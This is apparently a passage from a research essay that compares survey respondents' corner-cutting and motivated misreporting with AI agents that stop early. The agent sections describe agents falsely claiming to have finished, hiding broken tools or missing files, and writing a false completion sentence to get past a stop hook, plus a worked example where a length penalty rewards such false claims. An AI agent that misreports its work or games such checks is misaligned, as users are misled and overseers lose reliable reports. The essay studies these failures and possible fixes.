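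Some answers that look like shortcuts are sincere. A student who likes all five teachers equally will rate them all the same, and someone who has never thought about a trade treaty answers truthfully by choosing "no opinion". A fast answer may come from a person who made up their mind years ago. Experiments handle this problem better than simple comparisons between people. If researchers randomly assign respondents to see the same grid early or late in the survey, sincere identical answers should be about equally common in both groups. More straightlining in the late group would then be evidence of satisficing, although researchers still could not tell which respondents had done it.

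Motivation is the hardest part of the formula to test because researchers seldom measure it directly. Only 3 of the 141 articles in the review used respondents' own reports of effort. More relied on substitutes, such as whether the topic mattered to the respondent (15 articles) or how long the interview took (9). When two of the reviewers independently coded the same articles, they agreed only two thirds of the time on whether an article had measured motivation.

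Oppenheimer and colleagues (2009) tested attention more directly by hiding an instruction in the text, for example to write "I read the instructions" somewhere on the page. A respondent who doesn't do this probably hasn't read the instruction. But the researchers only assumed that 336 Stanford students considering psychology as a subject would take the study seriously, and that 87 other students would be less motivated.

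Weak measurement makes the theory hard to refute. Roberts and colleagues found that when a study produces no effect, researchers usually conclude that respondents did not satisfice in that setting, rather than that the theory is wrong. They also found little research on whether people choose to satisfice. Krosnick's account suggests that people knowingly lower their standards, but Kool and colleagues (2010) found in laboratory experiments that people avoided the more mentally demanding of two options even when they were unaware of the difference. Respondents may therefore cut corners without deciding to. Inferring intent from an AI agent's early stop requires the same caution.

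### The predictors compared with agents

Each predictor has a rough counterpart in agents, but the comparison fails at a different point for each:

| In surveys | In agents | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Hard steps or a large amount of material | An agent may stop because it misjudges the size of the task, as when one saw 49 lines of a huge file and took them for the whole |
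| Ability | The model's capability | More able people satisfice less, but Fu saw early stopping get worse as models became more capable |
| Motivation | Rewards in training, and the effort setting | The rewards are fixed before the user's task begins |
| Late position | A long run and a filling context window | An agent does not tire, though its accuracy can fall as text accumulates |
| Announced length | A visible token budget | People often respond by declining the survey, while agents usually start the task anyway |
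| An interviewer who can see the respondent | A user or grader who can inspect the work | An agent may follow habits it learned under a grader that is no longer there |

Fatigue is probably the most misleading comparison between survey respondents and AI agents, because a person gets tired over an hour of questions, but a model's parameters do not change during a run. If an agent becomes less thorough late in a run, the cause must be something else, such as the text it has accumulated, the limits shown to it, or what it learned in training about when to finish. Removing the accumulated text should help if that text is the problem, but a learned habit of finishing after a certain amount of work could remain.

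The comparison between survey respondents and agents fails for motivation because people and agents come to avoid effort in different ways. Kool and colleagues found that people avoid mental effort even when it takes no extra time and causes no extra errors, and that incentives can reduce this avoidance. There is no evidence that a language model starts with such an aversion, but a length penalty can create a similar effect by making each token count against the model.

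That effect may outlast the penalty, just as Shen and colleagues' web agent kept stopping early after its 5-step limit was lifted. An interviewer can slow down or explain why an answer matters while the respondent is still deciding how hard to think. An agent's user can raise the effort setting or change the instructions, but cannot undo the penalty on effort that the model was trained with.

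## How respondents and interviewers misreport to avoid further questions

Some survey questions give people a reason to answer falsely, because one of the answers leads to more questions. Respondents who say they have held a part-time job, for example, may then have to say when it began and ended, how many hours they worked and in what industry. They can avoid these questions by answering "no" instead. Researchers call the first question a filter question, because it spares people follow-ups that do not apply to them.

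Motivated misreporting means giving a false answer to shorten the interview. *Motivated misreporting* (Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman, 2015), a chapter in Engel's *Survey Measurements*, distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of people hiding embarrassing facts, such as drug use, and points out that interviewers may do it too. Motivated misreporting resembles an agent's false report of completion more closely than straightlining does, because the false answer itself ends the work.

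### Two ways to lay out the same questions

Follow-ups can come straight after each filter, which researchers call the interleafed layout, or after all the filters, which they call the grouped layout. Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, illustrate the difference with questions about work:

| Interleafed | Grouped |
|---|---|
| Filter on full-time work | Filter on full-time work |
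| If yes: dates, hours, industry | Filter on part-time work |
| Filter on part-time work | Filter on self-employment |
| If yes: dates, hours, industry | For each yes: dates, hours, industry |
| Filter on self-employment | |
| If yes: dates, hours, industry | |

In the interleafed layout, someone who has held a full-time job knows by the second filter that a "yes" leads to more questions, while in the grouped layout they find this out only after answering every filter.

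Early experiments with questions about mental health found fewer "yes" answers to later filters in the interleafed layout. But people might have been avoiding a painful subject rather than a longer interview. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, therefore ran an experiment mainly on topics few people would mind discussing. The layout still generally affected answers, and its effect was larger when there were more filters and when the follow-ups were harder to answer.

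Bach and colleagues give the size of the effect in four sets of data. In each, the researchers had assigned respondents to a layout at random:

| Survey | Method | Respondents | "Yes" answers, grouped | "Yes" answers, interleafed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2011 | Telephone | 1,200 | 42.4% | 37.9% |
| Netherlands, April 2012 | Web | 3,767 | 42.9% | 36.6% |
| Netherlands, May 2012 | Web | 3,601 | 43.3% | 35.6% |
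| United States, 2013 | Face to face | 304 | 49.5% | 46.2% |

The paper's table swaps the names of the two layouts, but the text and later analysis show that the interleafed figures are lower. The American difference could be due to chance. The German survey had 18 filters with four follow-ups each. Its interleafed layout produced about 0.8 fewer "yes" answers per person, so the average respondent avoided about three questions.

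Errors of this size can matter outside experiments. The US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which is used to calculate the official measure of inflation, has many filter questions followed by detailed questions about spending. *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of her research, estimates that households underreport purchases by about 5 percentage points in the first round of interviews.

### Checking the answers against records

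A difference between the layouts doesn't show which is more accurate, because the interleafed layout may encourage false "no" answers or the grouped one may encourage false "yes" answers. Some people tend to answer "yes" to any yes-or-no question, a habit called acquiescence, and a long run of filter questions gives them many chances to do so without immediate follow-ups.

*Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) tested both explanations with the German telephone survey. The researchers had drawn the sample from administrative labour-market records, so they could check people's answers against those records. The records should contradict the extra "yes" answers in the grouped layout if acquiescence caused the gap, and "no" answers in the interleafed layout if avoidance caused it. The results strongly supported avoidance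 and gave less support to acquiescence. The researchers describe this as the first clear evidence that the grouped layout produces more accurate answers to filters.

Kreuter and colleagues had also validated some of their respondents' answers, and they found no evidence that grouping reduced errors. The later study deserves more weight on this point because it was designed to separate the two explanations. But it is a single survey, and Eckman and colleagues found that underreporting does not always occur. Researchers can also check answers against records only for some subjects. The German survey asked about clothing purchases as well as jobs, and labour-market records don't cover clothing purchases.

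Inattention is harder to rule out. Random assignment should make careless people equally common in both layouts, but people in the interleafed layout have usually answered more questions by the tenth filter, so they may be more tired and give it less thought. Fatigue could also explain why the effect grows with the number of filters and the difficulty of the follow-ups. It less easily explains why the errors favour "no", unless "no" also takes the least thought.

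A "no" that the records contradict may not be a deliberate lie. Someone who cannot remember whether they bought a cinema ticket last month could try to recall it or say "no", and the prospect of follow-up questions makes trying less attractive. The experiments show that follow-ups lead to false answers, but not how many respondents knew their answers were false.

### Whether people learn to say no

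According to Eckman and colleagues, respondents learn that the filters trigger follow-ups and then begin to answer "no". Consistent with this account, the effect grows over successive filters and is weak in the grouped layout, where respondents cannot learn about the follow-ups until they have answered all the filters.

If respondents remember that certain answers lead to more questions, they should misreport more the next time they take the same survey. Bach and Eckman (2018), in *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, tested this with the Dutch data, in which members of an online panel answered the same filters in two consecutive months, and found that misreporting did not increase. Eckman reports a similar result for more than 10,000 people who completed four rounds of the Consumer Expenditure Survey, whose answers tended to improve. Respondents seem to learn the pattern during an interview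 and forget it before the next one, or else those who keep coming back are conscientious enough to offset the effect.

Bach and colleagues also expected reluctant respondents to misreport more, since a person who barely agreed to an interview has a stronger reason to shorten it. They estimated how likely each person had been to take part and compared the least likely quarter of respondents with the most likely quarter. The gap between layouts was not reliably larger among the reluctant respondents in any of the four data sets. Smartphone users might also be expected to misreport more, because surveys are more burdensome on a small screen, but Eckman reports that they did not say "yes" to fewer filters and instead gave poorer answers to the follow-ups.

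The layout had no detectable effect in one web experiment. In *Motivated misreporting in crowdsourcing*, Hsieh, Sanders and colleagues gave a 30-minute questionnaire to crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and to members of an online panel. Across 29 filters, participants answered "no" an average of 11.5 times in the grouped layout and 11.6 times in the interleafed one, though the 388 completed questionnaires may have been too few to detect a small effect.

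### Screening interviews

Many surveys need a particular group of people, such as parents or teenagers, and begin by asking whether anyone in the household belongs to it. A single false "no" to this question avoids the entire interview. Screening for the 1997 cohort of the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth found only about 70% of the young people it was looking for, according to IAB's *Motivated Underreporting*, a project page of Germany's Institute for Employment Research. It found more than 90% of the people in every other age group, which the survey did not need.

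Respondents and interviewers both have a motive to report an eligible household as ineligible. A respondent who says nobody eligible lives there avoids the awkwardness of refusing and further calls from an interviewer trying to change their mind. Survey organisations often judge interviewers by their nonresponse rate but do not penalise them for finding few eligible households. Suppose an interviewer visits 40 eligible households and 10 refuse. The response rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. If the interviewer records the 10 refusals as ineligible, the rate becomes 30 out of 30, or 100%.

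Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman tested these motives in an American telephone survey of people aged 35 to 55. They varied whether the advance letter mentioned the age range, whether interviewers received a bonus, and how interviewers screened households. Interviewers asked some households about the target ages and asked others to list everyone who lived there, which reveals less about who is eligible.

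The list yielded the highest proportion of eligible households, which suggests that respondents were leaving eligible people out under the other methods. It also produced the lowest response rates, so some people who could no longer avoid the interview with a false answer may have refused instead. But interviewers who completed more screenings tended to find fewer eligible households, so some of them may also have been wrongly screening people out.

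### Interviewers who shorten the interview

Interviewers know the whole questionnaire and use it repeatedly, so they have far more opportunity than respondents to learn which answers save time. Josten and Trappmann (2016), in *Interviewer Effects on a Network-Size Filter Question*, studied this in PASS, an annual German survey about work and poverty. PASS asks how many close friends and relatives a person has outside the household. In the survey's first two years, the answer led to no further questions. In the third, interviewers had to ask five questions about each of the three closest contacts, so an interviewer who recorded no contacts could skip 15 questions.

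The organisation that ran the interviews paid its telephone interviewers by the hour and monitored them often. It paid face-to-face interviewers a fixed amount per interview and could not supervise them closely, so a shorter interview meant a higher hourly wage. The table shows how often each group recorded fewer than three contacts:

| Interviewers | Year 2, no follow-ups | Year 3, up to 15 follow-ups |
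|---|---|---|
| Telephone, paid by the hour | 13.6% | 14.1% |
| Face to face, paid per interview | 28.7% | 40.2% |

People without a listed telephone number were more likely to receive a visit and may have fewer friends. That could explain the difference in the second year but not the jump in the third, which also appears among people who took part in both years. For 2,996 respondents who saw the same face-to-face interviewer twice, the average number of contacts, counting no more than three, fell from 2.46 to 2.19. For 5,330 people interviewed by telephone both times, it stayed at 2.75.

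Respondents are unlikely to have caused this. They had answered the same question before without any follow-ups, and they had to give a number before they could discover that follow-ups had been added, which the interviewers already knew. The short networks were also concentrated among certain interviewers. Of those who did at least ten face-to-face interviews, the lowest tenth recorded three or more contacts in at most 21% of their interviews. The corresponding figure for telephone interviewers was 78%.

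Evidence on whether interviewers get worse with practice is mixed. Josten and Trappmann report that Kosyakova, Skopek and Eckman (2015), who also studied PASS, found that face-to-face interviewers recorded fewer "yes" answers to filters as they gained experience, while telephone interviewers tended to record more. Differences between interviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in answers, so the average filter is much less vulnerable than the question about friends. Josten and Trappmann found that, within a single year of interviewing, the number of contacts dipped over an interviewer's first few interviews and then rose again, rather than declining steadily.

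### Pay and supervision

The PASS comparison cannot separate the effect of pay from that of supervision, because the interviewers with a financial reason to cut interviews short were also the unsupervised ones. Kreuter and colleagues varied pay alone in a telephone survey, paying some interviewers per case and others by the hour, and found no difference in the answers to filter questions. They suggest that routine monitoring kept the interviewers honest under both pay schemes.

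There is some direct evidence that monitoring interviewers reduces misreporting. Olbrich's dissertation on errors in survey data studied face-to-face interviews that interviewers recorded, with the respondent's consent, so that others could later check the interviewers' behavior. The recordings substantially reduced errors that were probably deliberate. Payment per case may still tempt unsupervised interviewers to misreport, but measuring how much would require an experiment that varies their pay.

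### What carries over to agents

An agent that admits to leaving 46 files unread may be told to read them, much as a respondent who answers "yes" may be asked follow-up questions. Resource pressure may therefore cause false reports directly. In the earlier example of an agent choosing between a false claim and disclosure, the run ended with the report, so a length penalty affected both choices equally. If the harness instead sends the agent back to work whenever it discloses a gap, and the extra tokens count against it, disclosure leads to a larger penalty than the false claim.

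With the invented scores from that example and a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, an agent that discloses the gap has to finish the task and earns 0.35, while one that falsely claims completion earns 0.50 if the grader believes most claims. Without the penalty, the first agent earns 0.95 and the second 0.70. Here, the length penalty gives the agent a reason to misreport as well as to stop. None of the training experiments described earlier tested this arrangement.

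Respondents learn the pattern over several filter questions, and interviewers can learn it over many interviews. An agent usually writes only one final report per task, so it would mostly have to learn over many attempts in training that honesty brings more work. A user who answers every admission with more instructions might teach it something similar within a long session, but the filter experiments don't provide evidence that a language model would respond that way.

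The value of independent records carries over most directly from surveys to agents. Smyth and colleagues checked agents' reports against trajectories, and Eckman and colleagues checked survey answers against labour-market records, because a false report can read exactly like a true one. A trajectory is in some ways the better record because it covers every tool call, whereas labour-market records can be used to check answers about jobs but not about clothes. However, a trajectory cannot show whether the agent took in what it opened.

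An AI agent is more like the interviewer than the respondent, because agents and interviewers both do a job for someone else and then supply the record of it. An interviewer who enters "no close friends" without asking the question is acting much like an agent that reports on a file it never opened. In both cases, the person reading the result sees nothing missing.

### Where the comparison fails

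A respondent who says "no" to avoid further questions saves time and tedium, but the prospect of further work can make an agent less honest only if training has penalized that work.

The effects also differ in size. In the German telephone survey, the interleafed layout reduced "yes" answers by roughly a tenth, while agents in OverclaimBench misled the user in four out of five incomplete runs. These figures measure different things, but a mild reluctance to take on more work seems unlikely to explain a rate as high as the agents'.

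A false "no" about a part-time job also does little to impress anyone, so the filter experiments come close to isolating the wish to avoid work. But an agent that claims to have finished may both avoid further work and earn a better score. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, agents hid broken tools and missing files although they could not complete the task as instructed. Admitting the problem would have taken little extra work, so something other than avoiding work must explain much of the concealment.

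## Which survey changes reduced corner-cutting without distorting answers

Checks against labour-market records confirmed that moving the follow-up questions to the end made answers to filter questions more accurate. Few other survey changes have passed such a strict test. Many reduce hurried or identical answers, but a person can answer slowly, vary their ratings and still be wrong. Someone who thinks harder may also use the time to find a more flattering answer.

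A successful change makes signs of satisficing rarer without making answers less accurate. Researchers can test whether those signs become rarer by randomly assigning people to the old or new version and counting fast answers or straightlining in each group. To test accuracy, they need something to compare the answers with.

Researchers can check answers about facts such as voting against official records, and answers to arithmetic questions against the correct ones. Opinions have no right answer, so researchers look for relationships that ought to exist. For example, answers about diet and exercise should help predict a person's weight. Researchers can also repeat an experiment with a known result. If a change in wording reliably shifts the answers of people who read the question, inattentive people will dilute the shift, so a larger shift suggests that more people are reading.

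### Fewer questions for each person

Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) cut the European Social Survey from 50 to 35 minutes in an experiment in Austria and found that it made little difference. They say a version of about 20 minutes had done well in an earlier test in Austria, Hungary and Serbia, so small cuts may not be enough.

Dividing the same questions between two requests did not help either. In the experiment in *Modular Survey Design*, people finished one part of a survey and were then asked to complete another. Fewer people took part fully, and those who did skipped as many questions and made as many errors as with the undivided survey.

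A split questionnaire reduces the work without dropping any topic. Researchers divide the questions into modules, give each person only some of the modules, and use statistical models to estimate the missing answers from the ones that person gave. In *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length*, Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017) tested the idea on 732 people who had taken an 18-minute web survey. Six questions about diet and exercise came about 3 minutes into the survey for a random half and about 10 minutes in for the others. The researchers then deleted the answers of a random third of the early group and estimated them 25 times, so that the results would reflect the uncertainty of the estimates.

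| Measure | Asked early | Asked late | Simulated split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from early answers (7-point scale) | – | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Correlation between eating vegetables and eating sweets | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Variation in body mass index that the answers explain | 25% | 17% | 18% |

People who eat more vegetables should tend to eat fewer sweets, but a respondent who isn't reading closely may give both the same rating. The negative correlation between the two was about half as strong when the questions came late in the survey, and the split recovered half of that loss. The split recovered little of the answers' lost ability to predict body mass index, though a different statistical model put the recovered share at 22%.

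Estimating missing answers adds random error, which could cancel the benefit. The researchers therefore compared the mean square error, which combines both problems:

mean square error = bias² + variance

For the question about vegetables, late placement shifted the average by 0.71 points, which gives an error of about 0.5. The split shifted it by 0.01 points and had a slightly larger variance, which gives an error of about 0.01.

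This comparison favours the split, because its answers came from the same people as the early answers used as the standard. The early answers were also more flattering. In them, people reported more vegetables, fruit and exercise relative to what they thought they should have. We can't tell from the averages alone which group was more accurate. The link with body mass index is better evidence for the early answers, although people reported their own height and weight.

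Nobody in this experiment received a shorter questionnaire. Respondents gave better answers to early questions, and a model could fill many of the gaps, but a real split questionnaire still has to put some questions last. GESIS's *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter* (2025) adds that how researchers build the modules affects the quality of the estimates.

The same survey also varied the layout, showing the questions in a grid, in a list on one page, or one to a page. Peytchev and Peytcheva used only the answers from separate pages, because earlier analysis had found the least error there. Putting the questions together encouraged straightlining and made the answers correlate more strongly, which a researcher could easily mistake for consistency.

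Shorter wording may also help. Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, found that attention depends on how much text people have to read, and recommend shortening questions rather than removing the people who don't read them.

### Promises to answer carefully

Charles Cannell, Peter Miller and Lois Oksenberg tried to increase motivation instead. In their 1981 article on interviewing, they complained that nearly all interviewers went too fast and wrote that "the interviewer's major goal seems to be to finish the interview" (quoted in Educational Research Methods' *Pacing the interview*). The German interviewers who recorded no close friends had the same goal and a financial reason for it.

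Cannell and his colleagues asked people to sign a promise to work hard at giving complete and accurate answers. Interviewers also gave scripted feedback, thanking people for careful answers and asking those who had hurried to think again. The method was meant to increase both effort and candour. According to Educational Research Methods, the 1981 article says interviewers should encourage people to report even potentially embarrassing material.

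The signed promise generally improved the answers, but people made it in person to an interviewer. Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, tested an online version on 2,565 members of volunteer panels. Half of them saw a request to read each question carefully and think before answering, and could click "Yes" or "No, but I will participate anyway". The others saw a thank-you message of the same length. Of those who saw the request, 99% agreed to it. On average, the group that saw the request answered 2.0 of seven arithmetic questions too fast to have read them properly, compared with 2.4 in the other group.

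Two other tests of online pledges gave less clear results. Katz, Virgile and colleagues (2021), in *Can you commit to this survey?*, asked 75 of the 158 people in a US Census Bureau study to make a pledge, and all 75 agreed. Of those asked about mortgages, 26% of the pledge group later said they had consulted their records, compared with 13% of the others. But only 39% of the pledge group gave a usable explanation of private mortgage insurance, compared with 58% of the others, and other questions showed no clear pattern. People who have just promised to be careful may also be more inclined to say they checked their records, even if they had not.

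Hibben, Felderer and Conrad had better evidence on accuracy because they compared answers in a German employment survey with administrative records. Their summary, *Respondent commitment*, reports encouraging effects, particularly when they compared people who made the promise with people who declined it. People who agree to a promise are probably more conscientious to begin with, so this comparison likely exaggerates the promise's effect.

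### Prompts for people who answer too fast

A computer can also prompt people as soon as they answer too fast. Conrad and colleagues set a limit of 350 milliseconds per word, or 3.5 seconds for a ten-word question. Anyone who answered faster saw a message noting their speed and offering a chance to go back. In six experiments, 37% to 85% of people who received no prompts answered at least one of seven questions too fast.

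Among people who sped at least once, prompts reduced the number of fast answers by 10% to 24%, although in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance. A single prompt worked about as well as repeated ones, and prompts worked as well late in the questionnaire as early. Few people quit the survey. In the worst case, seven people quit when the prompt appeared every time, compared with none in the group without prompts.

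The arithmetic questions show whether slower answers were also better. The experiment with the pledge assigned prompts independently, so the same respondents provide a test of both methods. The table gives the share who got at least six of the seven questions right:

| Education | No prompts | Prompts | No pledge | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 8.9% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
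| Some college | 16.0% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 34.3% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 38.8% |

Overall, prompts made no difference to accuracy, with 22.6% of respondents reaching this score with them and 22.0% without. Accuracy did rise among people with some college education. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the questions were too hard for the least educated and easy enough for graduates that extra time hardly mattered. But graduates were far from perfect, and they improved with the pledge. The evidence for the prompt result (p = 0.04) is much weaker than for the pledge result (p < 0.001), and the gain could easily be a chance difference in one of three groups.

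Prompts did not reliably improve behaviour on later questions. In the arithmetic experiment, straightlining fell from 12.8% to 9.5%, and to 6.2% among people who had received both a prompt and the pledge, but three earlier experiments found no reliable reduction.

Prompts may also make people less candid. Conrad and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Conrad in which prompts slowed people down but led them to give more socially desirable answers about marijuana use and exercise. A message right after a hurried answer makes it obvious that a person or program is monitoring the responses.

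### Trap questions

Trap questions contain a hidden instruction, like the one Oppenheimer and colleagues used. One asks for a person's favourite newspaper sections, but the introduction tells them to tick only "Classified" and "None of the above". Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, found that 42% of 139 articles from 2019 in a leading psychology journal had used such checks to exclude participants.

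People who fail the checks do answer less accurately than people who pass. Li (2022), in a dissertation chapter written with R. Michael Alvarez, compared answers from a survey after the 2018 US election with official records and found this for every type of check used.

However, some people fail on purpose. In *Comparing types of attentiveness measures*, Lundmark, Silber and colleagues (2023) asked people afterwards whether they had noticed the instruction. Some had noticed it but chosen not to follow it, perhaps because they found the request silly or preferred to answer the question truthfully.

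In *Can We Turn Shirkers into Workers?* (2016), Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances tested whether careless people could be made careful, rather than just identified. Across three studies, they tried several methods, including warnings and training on the attention checks. More people passed the checks, apparently because they had learned to look for them, but their answers to the real survey questions were no less noisy, and some people left the survey.

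This is a serious problem for any study that measures success only by the pass rate. Such a study treats passing the check as a sign that people paid attention to the other questions, but that sign can become less reliable once people know that researchers are checking.

### When attention makes answers more flattering

Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, tested whether messages to respondents reduced corner-cutting and whether they distorted answers. In November 2012, they randomly assigned 1,168 Americans to see one of four messages or none at the start of an online survey. The "audit" message warned that the researchers checked responses carefully and might discard careless ones. Another message added that answers were anonymous. The third asked respondents to commit to reading carefully, and the fourth promised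 to show them how their opinions compared with the nation's.

| Message | Passed first trap question | Passed second trap question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 64% |
| Audit | 66% | 79% |
| Audit and anonymity | 63% | 77% |
| Commitment | 46% | 76% |
| Promise of feedback | 39% | 69% |

The audit message also made people spend longer on the survey and skip fewer questions, so it best met the first condition. Promising feedback had no reliable effect on attention.

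Clifford and Jerit then counted socially desirable answers to seven questions about subjects such as voting, race, churchgoing and texting while driving. None of the messages changed the average number of these answers, but that alone does not show that the messages were harmless.

The commitment and feedback messages had opposite effects at different education levels, which the average did not show. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, each message added about 0.4 socially desirable answers. Among those who had not finished high school, the researchers' model implies about 0.6 fewer with the commitment message and 0.7 fewer with the feedback message.

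These differences might mean that everyone's answers had become more accurate, since educated people may really vote more and hold more of the approved attitudes. Clifford and Jerit therefore checked two of the answers against official records. Of the people not registered to vote, 39% had said they were, and of those who had not voted in 2010, 34% had said they had. Graduates who had not voted were 31 percentage points more likely to claim they had when they were promised feedback. Some of the messages seem to have made less educated people more honest about whether they were registered.

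The combined effect distorted the relationship between education and political participation:

| Correlation with education | Official records | No message | The four messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered to vote | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Voted in 2010 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.17 to 0.42 |

For registration, people who saw no message gave answers closer to the truth than people who saw any of the four messages, including the audit message that Clifford and Jerit recommend as the most effective. The results for voting are more mixed, because the survey understated the relationship when it showed no message.

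The estimates are imprecise because only 163 people in the sample were unregistered, and they were spread over five groups and several levels of education. A 31-point rise in false claims of registration among graduates could have been chance (p = 0.11). But the seven questions and the records show a similar pattern, which makes it harder to dismiss.

Clifford and Jerit offer two explanations. A message about careful checking may make people feel watched, so they try to make a good impression. Or the extra effort may itself distort answers, because people have to think to recognise the approved answer and adjust their own. If the second explanation is right, a change that makes people think harder could make answers to sensitive questions less honest even if nobody feels watched.

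More attention doesn't always have this effect. Telephone respondents in Holbrook and colleagues' surveys satisficed more and also gave more flattering answers. The commitment message worked better in other research by Clifford and Jerit (2016), on people who look up the answers to political knowledge questions. In some student samples, more than 40% admitted doing so. Asking respondents not to cheat reduced cheating only modestly, and asking them to commit to not cheating reduced it more. That commitment concerned one specific behaviour, and respondents could keep it without admitting anything embarrassing.

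### Dropping inattentive respondents

Researchers often remove respondents who fail an attention check instead of trying to change how people answer, but who counts as inattentive depends heavily on the check. In Clifford and Jerit's group without a message, removing those who failed the first trap question would have excluded 62% of respondents, compared with 36% for the second.

Removing them can make a result less accurate even if their answers are worse. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people pass a check and report their voting accurately, while the other 300 overstate their turnout by 15 percentage points:

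| True turnout of those who pass | True turnout of those who fail | True overall turnout | Estimate from everyone | Estimate without those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 54% | 58.5% | 60% |
| 54% | 54% | 54% | 58.5% | 54% |

In the first row, attentive people vote more, so removing inattentive people increases the error from 4.5 points to 6. In the second row, the two groups vote equally often, and removing inattentive people corrects the estimate. In both cases, the smaller sample increases random error by about a fifth. Li similarly concludes that the best approach depends on this trade-off between bias and variance, and on how closely attention is related to the behaviour being studied.

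In an experiment, removing people who fail a check given after the treatment can also bias the comparison. A dull or upsetting treatment may cause more people to fail, so the remaining groups may no longer match.

### How the changes compare

Grouping filter questions has the best support for accuracy. Of the other changes, those that reduce the work have better evidence on accuracy than those that police it:

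| Change, strongest evidence first | Less corner-cutting | Accuracy | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question per page instead of a grid | Less straightlining | Least error of three layouts | More pages |
| Split questionnaire | Opposite questions better distinguished | Closer to early answers, with a small gain in predicting body mass index | Some answers are estimates |
| Commitment pledge | Slightly fewer fast answers | Better arithmetic among graduates, otherwise mixed | More flattering answers from graduates in one study |
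| Prompts for fast answers | Fewer fast answers in most of six experiments | No overall gain | Possibly less candour |
| Warnings about checks | Many more people pass | Distorted link between education and registration | Some people may leave |
| Trap questions followed by exclusion | Removes careless people without changing them | Can improve or worsen estimates | Smaller, less representative sample |

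The top two positions are provisional because the evidence for both comes from one web survey, which only simulated the split. Moderately shorter questionnaires don't appear in the table because the Austrian experiment found little change in either direction.

Prompts have been tested in more experiments than any other change in the table, and would rank first if only the signs of satisficing counted. But prompts are triggered by fast answers, and they mainly changed how fast people answered. Separate pages and split questionnaires don't tell people that anyone is checking, so people have less reason to improve only the behaviour that researchers measure.

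## Changes that reduce early stopping and false reports in agents

A change can help agents finish more of their work or report more accurately on what they leave unfinished, but these two outcomes do not always improve together. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, the agents left fewer reviews incomplete but misled the user about a larger share of the incomplete ones.

### Smaller tasks and larger budgets

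In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes many ways he tried to keep Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from stopping early. Written instructions to work thoroughly and overcome a bias toward stopping did little, because the agent often ignored them. Dividing the work helped more. A planning agent split each large job into smaller tasks, reviewed what the workers had done, and added a new task for anything missing, so a worker that stopped early could delay the job but not end it.

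In Greenblatt's setup with Opus 4.6, it often helped to have another AI review the work and then start a new worker with a fresh context window. A fresh context should help if long runs or nearly full windows trigger early stopping, as his observations suggest. But his setup changed several things at once, so we don't know how much the fresh context helped.

Splitting a job among agents resembles a split questionnaire, which gives each respondent only some of the questions. Other agents can do the remaining tasks, whereas survey researchers have to estimate the missing answers. As with questionnaires, small reductions in each agent's workload may not be enough.

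Greenblatt's advice to set generous budgets suits agents that can decide for themselves when a vague task is complete. It is less clearly right for web-search agents. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, these agents answered more questions when they could see how much of their budget remained.

### A way to hand back unfinished work

Agents can waste a large budget on tasks they cannot finish. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 80 steps each for solvable repair tasks, then added obstacles, such as a source folder they had no permission to change. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents collected enough evidence to recognise this in 98.6% of runs, but in about a third they still used all their steps.

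The researchers then added a tool that let the agent hand the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Unsafe requests, such as attempts to guess passwords or disable tests, also became rarer. In a few cases, though, the change led agents to give up on problems that would have cleared if they had tried again.

The tool improved agents' decisions to stop more than their reports. On its form, agents were supposed to describe the obstacle, the evidence and the help they needed. They nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% of the forms only partly described the agent's own progress and what it had tested. Guo and colleagues found that agents hid problems more often when a fixed answer format left no obvious place to mention them. A separate required field for unfinished and untested work might help, though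 Chen and colleagues' result suggests agents would not always fill it in properly.

### Checklists and stop hooks

Greenblatt also gave his agents a checklist to complete before stopping, which included checking whether they had followed all their instructions. The checklist helped somewhat, and helped more when the agent also had to launch a second agent to review the work. But the first agent would fix some of the problems and then skip the remaining steps, or record a problem as future work instead of fixing it. Greenblatt had to tell it repeatedly to return to the start of the list.

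Agents followed the checklist reasonably well only when a stop hook enforced it. A stop hook is a check that the harness runs when an agent tries to end its turn, and that can send the agent back to work. Greenblatt's hook let the agent stop only after it wrote a fixed sentence saying it had completed the task and the whole checklist. Agents sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false.

The hook could detect the sentence but not whether it was true. An agent could stop early only by making a false statement, so the hook may have turned some silent omissions into explicit false claims. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found a similar problem in surveys, where respondents learned to pass attention checks without giving better answers to the real questions.

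Asking an agent to recheck a list can fail in the same way. Tang and colleagues describe a session in which a developer asked an agent to verify a feature item by item. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and that the feature worked. The developer tried it and immediately got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

A stop hook can also check the work directly. Anthropic lets developers base hooks on fixed rules or on a model's judgement. For the payments review, a script could compare the list of 221 files with the agent's tool calls and stop the agent from finishing until it had opened them all. The agent could not pass this check by falsely claiming to have read the files, but it could pass by reading one line of each, so even a script needs a condition close to what the user wants.

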